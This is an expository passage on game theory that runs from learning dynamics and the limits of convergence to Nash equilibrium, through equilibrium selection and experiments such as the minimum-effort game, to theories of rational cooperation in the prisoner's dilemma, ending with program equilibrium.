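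A population can be at rest without being at an equilibrium if some strategy is not in use. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators only stays as it is because there is no defector to copy, but a single defector is enough to make defection spread.

These results are all conditional, and none of them guarantees that a population will settle down. Some equilibria, such as the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, don't attract the populations near them. Whether an equilibrium does so can depend on who learns from whom. In the game of the two drivers, each driver yields with probability 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. If all drivers form one population and more than two thirds of them yield, going has the higher payoff and spreads. If fewer yield, yielding spreads, so the population returns to 2/3. If the drivers on each road form a separate population, however, the mixed equilibrium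 is unstable. Once more than two thirds of the drivers on one road yield, going becomes the better choice on the other road, which makes yielding more attractive on the first. The gap widens until all drivers on one road yield and none on the other do. The payoffs and the mixed equilibrium are the same in both cases, but the equilibrium is a good prediction only when all drivers form one population.

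### Play that never settles

Many economists believed that learning was the natural justification for equilibrium. An early model of learning was fictitious play, in which each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and makes a best reply to those frequencies. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which fictitious play fails to reach equilibrium. One version of his game is rock-paper-scissors with altered payoffs. The winner gets 1, and a player who loses or ties gets nothing. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time.

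Suppose Row has mostly been choosing rock and Column scissors. Paper does better against Row's record, so Column switches to it. Once Column has played enough paper, Row switches to scissors. Column then turns to rock, Row to paper, Column to scissors and Row to rock, and the cycle starts again. Each phase lasts longer than the one before because the players need more rounds to outweigh a longer record, so even the long-run frequencies keep swinging. Players using fictitious play treat the opponent's past moves as a fair sample from fixed odds. That assumption is false throughout the cycle, but the rule gives them no way to discover this.

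The players do better on this cycle than at the equilibrium. The cycle runs through the six outcomes in which somebody wins, so the two players' payoffs add up to 1 in every round. At the equilibrium they tie a third of the time, and their payoffs add up to 2/3 on average. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) report that payoffs on the cycle in a three-player game devised by James Jordan can be arbitrarily higher than at the equilibrium. They also prove that a cycle is stable under a continuous form of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator equation, so the cycling is not specific to one learning rule.

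Similar cycles occur in nature. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives the example of side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three colours. Orange males dominate blue ones, blue males cooperate to keep out yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate. The share of each colour rises and falls in turn.

### Limits on whole classes of rules

Later theorems cover many learning rules at once. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied uncoupled rules, under which players respond to their own payoffs and everyone's actions, but not to anyone else's payoffs. This restriction is realistic, since people in a market seldom know what their rivals want. They also assumed that the rule is smooth and deterministic and depends only on the current state of play. They proved that no such rule makes the equilibrium stable and attracting in every game, or even in every game with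 a single equilibrium.

*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) gives the argument for a family of three-player games in which each player's equilibrium strategy depends on a number in another player's payoffs. If that number changes, the player's equilibrium strategy changes, but the player's own payoffs stay the same and the player cannot see the difference. An uncoupled rule must therefore leave the player at rest at a range of strategies, since each is part of the equilibrium of some game in the family. So when a player is slightly off the equilibrium, the player's own rule does nothing to correct the error. The rates at which small errors grow or shrink add up to the sum of the players' self-corrections, which is zero, so the errors cannot shrink in every direction, as stability would require.

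Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that uncoupled players who randomise and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recounts. Remembering only one round is not enough. These rules resemble a search more than ordinary learning, because players try actions at random until they find a combination that nobody wants to leave.

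In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that more sophisticated players can learn to play as in an equilibrium. Their players form beliefs about each other's strategies in a repeated game, revise those beliefs by Bayes's rule and always maximise their expected payoffs. The proof assumes that the players' initial beliefs do not rule out anything that can happen.

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that this proviso is hard to meet. They took games like the coin-matching game, changed the payoffs by small random amounts and let each player know only their own. A player with such payoffs is almost never exactly indifferent between the two faces, so a rational player will choose one for certain. If both players could predict each other, Row would know which face was coming and match it. Column would foresee this and show the other face, making Row's prediction wrong. At least one of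 them must therefore keep predicting badly, whatever learning rule they use. The result depends on perfect rationality. Foster and Young later described nearly rational players who stay close to equilibrium most of the time.

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some games no continuous, deterministic learning rule converges to equilibrium, even if players' knowledge is unrestricted and the rule can depend on everybody's payoffs. The theorem covers rules that leave players at an equilibrium if they are already there. It defines convergence strictly, requiring some quantity that falls continually until play reaches an equilibrium and that has the same value at all equilibria connected to each other.

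The proof uses a two-player game in which each player has three strategies and the equilibria form a closed loop. The loop surrounds a hole, but the space of all strategy profiles has none. A convergent rule would have to shrink the whole space onto the loop while keeping every point of the loop fixed, which is like shrinking a solid disc onto its rim without tearing it. Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that equilibria exist, also implies that a disc cannot be shrunk this way.

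How much this matters for learning is debatable, because the game is very unusual, and almost any small change to its payoffs breaks the loop into separate equilibria. For games without such coincidences, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022, preprint) itself describes a rule that converges, which is to choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. The preprint also extends the theorem to a range of ordinary games if the goal is an approximate equilibrium, where no player could gain more than some small amount by switching. This amount can be up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. But this version assumes that players stop at every approximate equilibrium. Neither version covers rules that involve chance, since players who move at random will eventually land near an equilibrium.

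*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) finds the same obstacle in games where players adjust continuous quantities. It studies local equilibria, where, to a first approximation, no player can improve their payoff by making a small change. In the paper's zero-sum example, these equilibria form a loop and one separate point. A continuous deterministic method that stops at all of them, as the usual gradient methods do, cannot also draw play to them stably from every starting point. The result does not cover methods that use chance or aim for one chosen equilibrium.

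### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

Advising players to choose an equilibrium and move toward it does not explain much about how they learn, because someone has to find the equilibrium first. In work published in 2009, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed how hard this can be, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that it is just as hard with two players.

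Finding a Nash equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, a short computer program describes an enormous network of paths that never branch. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path. An end must exist, but nobody knows a method that is always much faster than walking along the path, which may be exponentially long. A fast method for finding equilibria would solve every problem in PPAD quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

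This result assumes that PPAD problems are hard, which nobody has proved, and it concerns the worst case, while many particular games are easy to solve. It also limits how quickly players can reach equilibrium, not whether they ever do. Milionis and colleagues point out that each step of a process can be simple to compute even when the point it converges to is extremely hard to compute.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, connect the two questions by conjecturing that if some rule reaches an equilibrium in every game and each of its steps is easy to compute, then all PPAD problems are easy. They prove this for the rule that heads straight for one equilibrium, and explain why a common method of proof is unlikely to settle the general case. So a practical deterministic rule that always reaches equilibrium may still exist, but seventy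 years of research have not produced one.

### What players without regret reach

Some learning rules guarantee a result in every game, but the result is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. A player's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned against the other players' actual moves and what the player did earn. A no-regret rule ensures that average regret per round shrinks to zero or below, whatever the others do. One simple example, multiplicative weights, keeps increasing the probability of actions with good records, and it becomes the replicator equation when the adjustments are very small.

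If every player uses a no-regret rule, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium gives each strategy profile *s* a probability *π*(*s*), such that for every player *i* and every action *a*,

Σ *π*(*s*) *pᵢ*(*s*) ≥ Σ *π*(*s*) *pᵢ*(*s*; *a*).

The left side is what the player expects from going along with the pattern, and the right side is what the player would expect from committing to *a* in advance while the others carried on as before. Aumann's correlated equilibrium is stricter because players must also have no reason to change their action after learning their own part in the pattern.

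Ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, shows how much looser the coarse version is. Suppose two players choose each action 100 times over 300 rounds, but always make the same choice as each other. Every round is a tie, so both finish with 0. A player who had always chosen rock would have had 100 wins, 100 losses and 100 ties, and also finished with 0. The same is true of paper and scissors. Neither player has any regret, so this pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet a player who noticed the pattern could win every round. When about to choose rock, for example, they would know that the opponent was too, and could choose paper instead.

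If each player has only two actions, the two concepts coincide, because committing to one action makes a difference only when the player was going to take the other. So in the stag hunt, no-regret players can mismatch in at most 3/8 of rounds in the long run, the same limit as for correlated equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, they must end up defecting almost all the time, because cooperating always gives a player at least 1 less than defecting.

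The guarantee applies to the whole record of play and implies little about any particular day. In their preprint, Milionis and colleagues cite a series of studies in which the averages are well behaved while play cycles or becomes chaotic.

### Games in which learning does settle

Defenders of the learning view can accept all of this and reply that players do reach equilibrium in many of the games that matter. Their best examples are potential games, which have a potential, a single quantity that changes by exactly the amount a player gains or loses whenever that player alone changes strategy. If players change one at a time, and only when they gain, every change raises the potential. A finite game has finitely many outcomes, so the players must eventually stop, and they stop at an equilibrium.

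Both games that opened the discussion have a potential. In the stag hunt it is 3 if both hunt hare, 1 if both hunt stag and 0 otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 for a lone defection and 3 for mutual defection. In each game the potential is highest at an outcome that is worse for both players than another available outcome, so although the potential explains why learning stops, it does not measure welfare.

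Two-player zero-sum games also support the defenders, at least as far as average play is concerned. If Row has no regret, Row has earned at least as much as the best single action would have earned against Column's average behaviour. The same is true for Column. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, both statements can hold only if the players' average strategies are best replies to each other, or very nearly so. The players who always tied fit this result. Each chose every action a third of the time, as in the equilibrium, though their choices were far from independent.

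A broader reply is that failures may be rare. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that in games with many players and comparatively few actions each, a simple rule leads to a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. The result is encouraging, but the fraction is taken over all possible games, and those that arise in markets or politics may not be typical.

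Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein appealed instead to slow, long-term change. They compared evolution to a streetcar. Selection among existing genes can bring a population to a stop that is not an equilibrium, as in Moran's examples, but sooner or later a new mutation gets on and the streetcar moves again. In a standard model where two genes shape behaviour, they proved that only a Nash equilibrium can be the terminus, where no further mutant can change how the population behaves. Their conclusion is conditional, like Weibull's, and describes where evolution must end "if it converges at all".

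### Predicting from the dynamics

Other researchers model learning without using equilibrium as the prediction. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) start with a game and a learning rule, and predict the set of states to which play can keep returning, allowing for tiny nudges along the way. In Shapley's game, this set includes both the cycle and the equilibrium. The equilibrium is included because play that starts exactly there stays there, but only the cycle attracts nearby play.

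Such sets can be very complicated, so researchers have recently tried to identify them from a simple diagram. Each cell of the payoff table becomes a point. An arrow joins each pair of cells that differ in only one player's action, and points to the cell that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a group of cells that no arrow leaves and in which you can follow arrows from any cell to any other. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection. The stag hunt has two, one for each of its pure equilibria, and Shapley's game has one, the cycle of six cells.

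The nine-cell game also has just one sink equilibrium, the cell of Middle and Centre, so learning narrows down the choice even though common knowledge of rationality excluded no strategy. Players who learn by the replicator equation may circle among the four corners for a while. But Left and Right then each come up half the time, so Middle earns 2 on average while Top and Bottom earn 1.5. Middle therefore spreads, and so does Centre for the same reason.

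When a game's sink equilibria differ from its Nash equilibria, the sink equilibria seem to be the better guide to where the replicator equation leads, according to *Preference graphs* (2025). Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames proved that each attractor of the equation, a smallest set that draws in all play starting near it, contains at least one sink equilibrium. They conjectured that the attractors and sink equilibria match exactly, but Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, found games in which they do not. In these games, play can drift out of a sink equilibrium through mixtures of strategies that the arrows do not represent.

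Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, reach a similar conclusion for a large family of no-regret rules. If a set of outcomes is stable and attracts nearby play, no player at a pure outcome in the set can profit by switching alone to an outcome outside it. However, they also construct a three-player game in which learning players drift away from a set that meets this condition. Predicting where learning leads can therefore require knowing the sizes of the payoffs as well as which outcomes each player prefers. The single points that attract nearby play are still exactly the strict Nash equilibria, in which any player who switches alone does worse.

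To predict play from the dynamics, the analyst needs a learning rule and a starting point as well as the payoffs, and seldom knows the rule or the starting point with much confidence. The prediction may also be very vague. In the coin-matching game, all four cells belong to one sink equilibrium, so the diagram rules out no outcome, while the Nash equilibrium at least gives the right average frequencies. For games like Shapley's, some economists have proposed predicting the average of play over the cycle as a compromise. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite experiments in which this average described people's choices better than the Nash equilibrium did.

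## The view that rational players reach the outcome better for all

A player who reasons as Nash's thesis describes, or who learns from experience, compares only the payoffs to their own strategies, not how good the outcomes are for everyone. Some theorists think this leaves out part of what it is to be rational, and their best evidence is a game that seems very easy. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

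Most people see at once that they should choose High. But both choosing Low is also an equilibrium, and rationality requires Row to choose High only if the chance that Column will do so is above 1/3. The same is true for Column. Each can justify High only by expecting the other to choose it, and common knowledge of rationality is just as compatible with expecting Low. Real players still settle on High easily, and the obvious explanation is that High is better for both of them and they both know it.

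A sceptic can explain the choice without appealing to the common good. A player with no idea what the other will do might think the other equally likely to choose High or Low, and High then has the higher expected payoff. But this explanation has Row treat Column's choice as random, when Column is a rational person thinking about the same problem.

If "better for both" is a good reason in this game, it may also be a reason to hunt stag, which is better for both hunters but riskier. Some theorists go further and apply the same reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma, where the outcome that is better for both players is not an equilibrium.

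### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten proposed a procedure for picking one equilibrium in every finite game, even when the game has several. One of their criteria is payoff dominance. An equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. In the stag hunt, the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the hare equilibrium because each player gets 4 rather than 3.

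The other criterion, risk dominance, picks the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. In a game with two players, two actions each and two pure equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. A hunter who deviates from the stag equilibrium drops from 4 to 3, so the product there is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who deviates from the hare equilibrium drops from 3 to 0, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9, which makes hare risk-dominant.

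*Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) sets out Harsanyi and Selten's reasoning for a more general definition, which gives the same answer here as multiplying losses. Row supposes that Column assigns some probability to the stag equilibrium being the solution. Row doesn't know this probability, so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Column will hunt stag only if the probability is above 3/4, so Row puts the chance of Column hunting stag at 1/4. Row also needs a chance above 3/4 to hunt stag, and so hunts hare. Column reasons in the same way and also hunts hare.

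Payoff dominance cannot help when the players prefer different equilibria, as they do in the fifth example of Nash's 1951 paper:

| | Column plays α | Column plays β |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **Row plays b** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Column prefers the equilibrium at a and α, while Row prefers the one at b and β. The usual welfare standards don't separate them either, because both have a total payoff of 3 and give the worse-off player 1. Risk dominance favours the first equilibrium. Row would lose 5 by leaving it and Column would lose 6, a product of 30, compared with losses of 3 and 2 from leaving the second, a product of 6. Nash said that tests also favoured the first equilibrium, but he gave no details of them, as van Damme noted at the seminar published by Kuhn and colleagues, so this is weak evidence.

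Risk dominance, unlike payoff dominance, does not depend on how good an outcome is, and neither does the definition of equilibrium. Suppose we give each stag hunter a bonus of 2 whenever the other hunts hare. Hunting hare together now pays 5 each, while hunting stag together still pays 4. A hunter who switches alone still loses 1 from the stag equilibrium and 3 from the hare equilibrium, so hare remains risk-dominant. But the payoff-dominant equilibrium has changed from stag to hare.

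When the criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, so their theory selects stag in the stag hunt. They admitted they had not derived this priority from anything more basic. In a postscript, they discussed Aumann's argument that talking before the game may not create trust, and concluded that anyone who thinks payoff dominance is essential to rationality has to build it into the concept of rationality from the start. Harsanyi later changed his mind, and in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995) he instead measured each player's incentive to use each strategy and selected the equilibrium that these incentives made most probable.

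The outcome this view predicts can also depend on who counts as "all". Van Damme describes a game in which a third player can either end play, which gives everyone 1, or leave the decision to the first two. If the first two then both choose one action, all three players get 2. If both choose the other action, they get 3 each and the third player gets nothing. If their actions differ, nobody gets anything. The equilibrium that gives everyone 2 is better for all three players than ending the game. But once the third player leaves the decision to the first two, the same principle, applied to those two alone, selects the outcome that gives them 3 each. A third player who foresees this will end the game.

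### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate their choices using information outside the payoff table. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people to name heads or tails, on the understanding that they would win a prize only if a partner named the same one. Of 42 people, 36 named heads. He also asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

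In the coin question, heads and tails have identical payoffs. Harsanyi and Selten wanted the solution of a game to depend only on its mathematical structure, so they would have had to treat the two words alike. That leaves the mixed equilibrium, in which partners match half the time. Two people drawn at random from Schelling's 42 would have matched about three times in four. Each person looks for an answer that stands out, which Schelling called a focal point, and expects the other to do the same. Language, habit and shared history determine what stands out.

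An outcome can stand out because it is best for everyone, which would explain why people choose High. But in a village that has always hunted hare, custom makes hare the focal point, even though every villager would be better off if they all hunted stag. The quality of an outcome is therefore one of several clues to what others will do. A rational player may use it, but need not give it more weight than custom.

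### A small doubt about the payoffs

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed selecting an equilibrium using models in which players observe the payoffs with slight errors. These models, now called global games, use neither labels nor the common good to select it.

Let hare be worth *x* to anyone who hunts it, where every value of *x* from −1 to 5 is equally likely. Stag is still worth 4 to each hunter if both choose it and nothing to a hunter who chooses it alone. Each hunter observes *x* with a small error, independent of the other hunter's. A hunter who sees a value clearly above 4 knows that hare is better whatever the other does, and one who sees a value clearly below 0 knows that stag is.

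If a hunter sees a value right at the edge of the upper region, the other hunter's observation is equally likely to be higher or lower, and if it is higher, the other will hunt hare. The chance that the other hunts stag is therefore at most 1/2, which makes stag worth at most 2. Hare is worth about 4, so this hunter also chooses hare. The same argument then applies to a hunter who sees a slightly lower value, and repeating it extends the hare region down to 2. The same reasoning from the other end extends the stag region up to 2. A hunter should therefore choose stag after seeing a value below 2 and hare after seeing one above it.

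In our stag hunt, hare is worth 3, so both players hunt hare. They do so even if their errors are so small that both are sure they would get more by hunting stag together. Row knows that *x* is close to 3, but cannot rule out that Column thinks that Row thinks, and so on through enough steps, that *x* is above 4. In games with two players and two actions each, this method always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

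Learning can favour the safer equilibrium too. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Young, studied populations that adjust towards better replies but occasionally make mistakes. In a population of 100 hunters who all hunt stag, about 25 simultaneous mistakes are enough to make everyone switch to hare, while switching back takes about 75. If mistakes are rare, the switch back to stag is so much less likely that the population hunts hare nearly all the time.

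Larger groups make the better equilibrium harder to reach. Suppose *n* hunters each get 1 if all of them hunt stag, stag hunters get nothing if anyone hunts hare, and hunting hare always yields *x*. According to van Damme, payoff uncertainty leads the hunters to choose stag only if *x* is below 1/*n*. Under Harsanyi and Selten's general definition of risk dominance, the condition is that (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻¹ be greater than *x*. The thresholds for *x* are about 0.33 and 0.38 for three hunters, and about 0.07 and 0.13 for fifteen. The two methods disagree when *x* lies between their thresholds, but under both, a large group will hunt stag only if *x* is very small.

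### The minimum-effort experiments

A well-known series of experiments tested whether groups of about this size can reach an equilibrium that is better for everyone. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, reported the results, and Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes them in detail. Between 14 and 16 students at Texas A&M University played together for several rounds without communicating. In each round, each student chose an effort from 1 to 7, and then learned the lowest effort anyone in the group had chosen. The payoff in dollars was

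0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Everyone choosing the same effort level is an equilibrium at any of the seven levels, because raising effort alone costs a student ten cents a step and gains nothing, while lowering it alone saves ten cents a step but loses twenty. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium in which everyone chooses 7. Crawford points out that the game has no conflict of interest, since this equilibrium is the best possible outcome for every player.

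The students' choices varied widely at first and then fell fast. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, so a student could lose nothing by choosing 7. Immediately, 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent did. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent of the students dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds.

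The payoffs help to explain this. Suppose a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 rather than 1 gains 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone does not, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. That requires a little over 50 per cent confidence in a single partner, but about 95 per cent confidence in each of 14 others choosing independently. In the same experiments, pairs who stayed together usually reached the highest effort, although they could also hope to influence each other's later choices.

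Later experiments with other payoffs have given more encouraging results, but these students are a clear counterexample to the claim that players will reach an equilibrium because it is better for all of them. They knew which equilibrium was best, and nobody stood to gain from a worse one, but doubting that everyone else would choose 7 was enough reason for a student to choose a lower number.

### Choosing a disposition

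In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection, but it is not an equilibrium, so a rule for choosing among equilibria cannot select it. Theorists who think rational players would cooperate in a single round therefore have to revise the standard account of what a rational player chooses or compares.

The philosopher David Gauthier applied rational choice to dispositions in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the higher payoff. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people they expect to cooperate, and defects against everyone else. If people can see one another's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser finds nobody to exploit and gets 1.

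Gauthier did not need to assume perfect insight. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them wrongly trusts a straightforward maximiser. With our payoffs, a constrained maximiser expects 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* and a straightforward one expects 1 + 4*rq*. Constraint pays better if

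*p*/*q* > 3/2 + 1/(2*r*).

*p* must be more than 2.5 times *q* if half the population is constrained, and more than 6.5 times *q* if only a tenth is.

The argument assumes that people can adopt a disposition, that others can detect it, and that an action is rational if it comes from a rational disposition. Critics dispute the last assumption. When the time comes to act, defecting against a partner who is about to cooperate still yields 5 rather than 3. A quick temper may be useful because other people will avoid provoking you, but that doesn't make every outburst rational.

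The game theorist Ken Binmore, in *Playing Fair* (1994), objected that visible dispositions change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses without any sign of what the other will do. If players first adopt dispositions that others can see, they are playing a larger game, in which cooperation may be an ordinary equilibrium.

### Reasoning as a team

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds the strategy profile that is best for the group, and does their part in it. Team reasoning requires players to think of themselves as a group, have a standard for judging what is good for it, and be confident enough that the others are reasoning in the same way. Bacharach thought that whether someone sees a problem as "ours" is a matter of psychology, and that standards of rationality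 apply only to the reasoning that follows. Sugden emphasised that members need a reason to believe that the others will do their parts.

Team reasoning solves the game of High and Low in one step. Binmore's usual reply, that players who care about the group have different payoffs, is less effective here. If each player's utility is the total payoff, both choosing High gives each a utility of 4, both choosing Low gives each 2, and both outcomes are still equilibria. In the stag hunt, the totals are 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they differ, so two unselfish hunters can also keep hunting hare. Players can't work out what to expect from each other just by caring about each other, but team reasoning gives them a common way to do so.

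Bacharach also allowed for people who don't reason as a team. Suppose each hunter is a team reasoner with probability *w* and otherwise hunts hare. If the team reasoners hunt stag, the expected total is 6 − 6*w* + 8*w*², which is above 6 only if *w* is above 3/4, so they need as much confidence that the other will hunt stag as an ordinary hunter does. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the group judges outcomes by the total, team reasoners should cooperate however rare they are, because even a lone cooperator raises the total from 2 to 5. If it looks instead at the expected payoff of the worse-off player, they should cooperate only if *w* is above 1/2.

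Binmore's reply is stronger in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cares about the group may, like the decent player described earlier, have different utilities from those in the table. If the table is right, the team reasoner gives up a guaranteed gain for an aim other than their own. Bacharach and Sugden can accept this, since they describe how members of a team should reason. Their theory does not show that a rational individual has to reason as a member of a team.

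### Superrationality and its descendants

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation without appealing to any group. He assumed that the players face a symmetric game, that reasoning alone determines the right choice, and that all of them reason perfectly and know this about each other. He concluded that "either all rational players will choose D or all rational players will choose C" (quoted in Fourny, 2017, *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*). That leaves mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, and mutual defection, which gives each 1, so a rational player cooperates. Hofstadter called this superrationality. He put the dilemma, with the payoffs in our table, to twenty friends and acquaintances. Each made one choice to be played against all the others, and fourteen defected.

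Symmetry implies that the two players will make the same choice, but that choice could be defection. To conclude that they should cooperate, Row has to reason as though Row's choice determined Column's. Binmore called this the fallacy of the twins. Two identical calculators given the same sum show the same answer, but pressing a different key on one has no effect on the other. Even Aumann's correlated equilibrium, which allows the players' choices to be linked, never includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does.

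Defenders of Hofstadter reply that one choice can depend on another without being caused by it. Fourny (2018), in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, argues that if Row had chosen differently, Column, who reasons identically, would have done so too. Fourny drops the standard assumption that players choose independently, but keeps the assumptions that they have consistent preferences and maximise utility.

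Fourny's example is a baker who can hand a loaf to a customer before she pays. If she takes it as settled that she has the loaf, she does best to leave without paying, and a baker who foresees this will not hand it over. But if she believes that the baker correctly predicted her choice, she reasons that he would not have given her the loaf if she were going to leave without paying, so she pays. Fourny offers this as an addition to Nash's theory.

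Whether Row should reason like this depends on how closely Column's choice follows Row's. Fourny (2017) says that the players only have to believe that they predict each other perfectly, and that it doesn't matter whether they are right. That belief may explain why someone cooperates, but it is a poor basis for advising them to, because a player who mistakenly holds it about a defector cooperates and gets 0. The belief is plausible for two exact copies in identical situations, but much less so for two rational strangers.

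Fourny's own solution concept extends superrationality to games that are not symmetric, provided that no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. It removes outcomes in rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting, so the first round removes the two outcomes in which someone gets 0. In the outcomes that remain, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 1, so the second round removes mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation. If an outcome survives, it is unique and Pareto-efficient, but in some games no outcome survives.

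Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, let the players randomise and assume that both will choose the same probability *p* of cooperating. In our table, each player's expected payoff is then 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is highest when both always cooperate. If a lone defector got 9 instead of 5, the best *p* would be 0.7, which gives each player the expected payoff of 3.45 worked out earlier.

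Sasidevan and Sinha say that Binmore's main objection to Hofstadter is that he limits the players to the diagonal of the table, where their actions match, and so turns two individual decisions into one collective one. They reply that their players can end up in any cell because the players randomise independently. But Sasidevan and Sinha still require both players to use the same probability. In the version with 9, a player who switched alone from cooperating with probability 0.7 to always defecting would have an expected payoff of 6.6, so the same objection applies to the choice of probabilities.

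### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer uses similar arithmetic to give an account of how people cooperate out of solidarity, and does not try to derive cooperation from self-interest. In a simple Kantian equilibrium, which he discusses in *How We Cooperate* (2019), each player asks which strategy they would like everyone to adopt. In a more general version, for players in different positions, no player would want everyone to scale their efforts up or down by the same proportion. Players keep their ordinary payoffs but consider only changes that everyone makes together, and they must trust enough of the others to do the same.

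The two firms described earlier face a price of 13 minus their total output and a unit cost of 1. In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If each instead follows the Kantian rule and chooses the output it would like both to choose, each produces 3 and earns 18. A firm that alone broke the rule could then produce 4.5 and earn 20.25, so the arrangement lasts only if both keep to it. The arrangement also benefits only the firms, since their customers pay 7 per unit instead of 5.

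### Playing again

Players who expect to meet again need none of these premises to cooperate. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma round after round, and a payoff in the next round is worth *δ* times as much to them as the same payoff now. This discount factor can reflect impatience, or the chance that there will be another round. Under a strategy known as grim trigger, a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. If both use it, each expects

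3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*).

A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, that is, if *δ* ≥ 1/2. The threat to defect for ever is credible because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium. But there must be no known last round. Otherwise both players would defect in that round, which would leave them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

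Grim trigger illustrates a more general result, the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. In an endlessly repeated game, sufficiently patient players can obtain in equilibrium any average payoffs that some pattern of play would give them, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can hold them to.

In our prisoner's dilemma, the lowest payoff a player can be held to is 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies easily. So does a pattern in which Column always cooperates and Row defects every second round, which gives Row an average of 4 and Column 1.5. If any departure from the pattern leads to permanent defection, neither player gains by departing as long as *δ* is at least about 0.85. Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium.

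Repeating the prisoner's dilemma makes the better outcome possible, but it also makes the prediction that players will reach an equilibrium much less specific. A single round has only one equilibrium, whereas with patient players the repeated game can have infinitely many, some fair and some exploitative.

Repeated play can also present players with the same choice as the stag hunt. If they choose only between grim trigger and permanent defection, a player who leaves mutual grim trigger loses 4*δ* − 2 per round, and one who leaves mutual defection loses 1 − *δ*. Cooperation is an equilibrium once *δ* reaches 1/2, but it is risk-dominant only if *δ* is above 3/5. At *δ* = 0.55, two players could keep cooperating if each expected the other to, but a player who thought the other equally likely to use either strategy would do better to defect.

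### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that players can get similar results in a single round if each submits a program that can read the other program's text before choosing an action. Suppose Row submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Column submits the same program, both get 3. If Column submits anything else, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing programs alone, so the pair of identical programs is an equilibrium.

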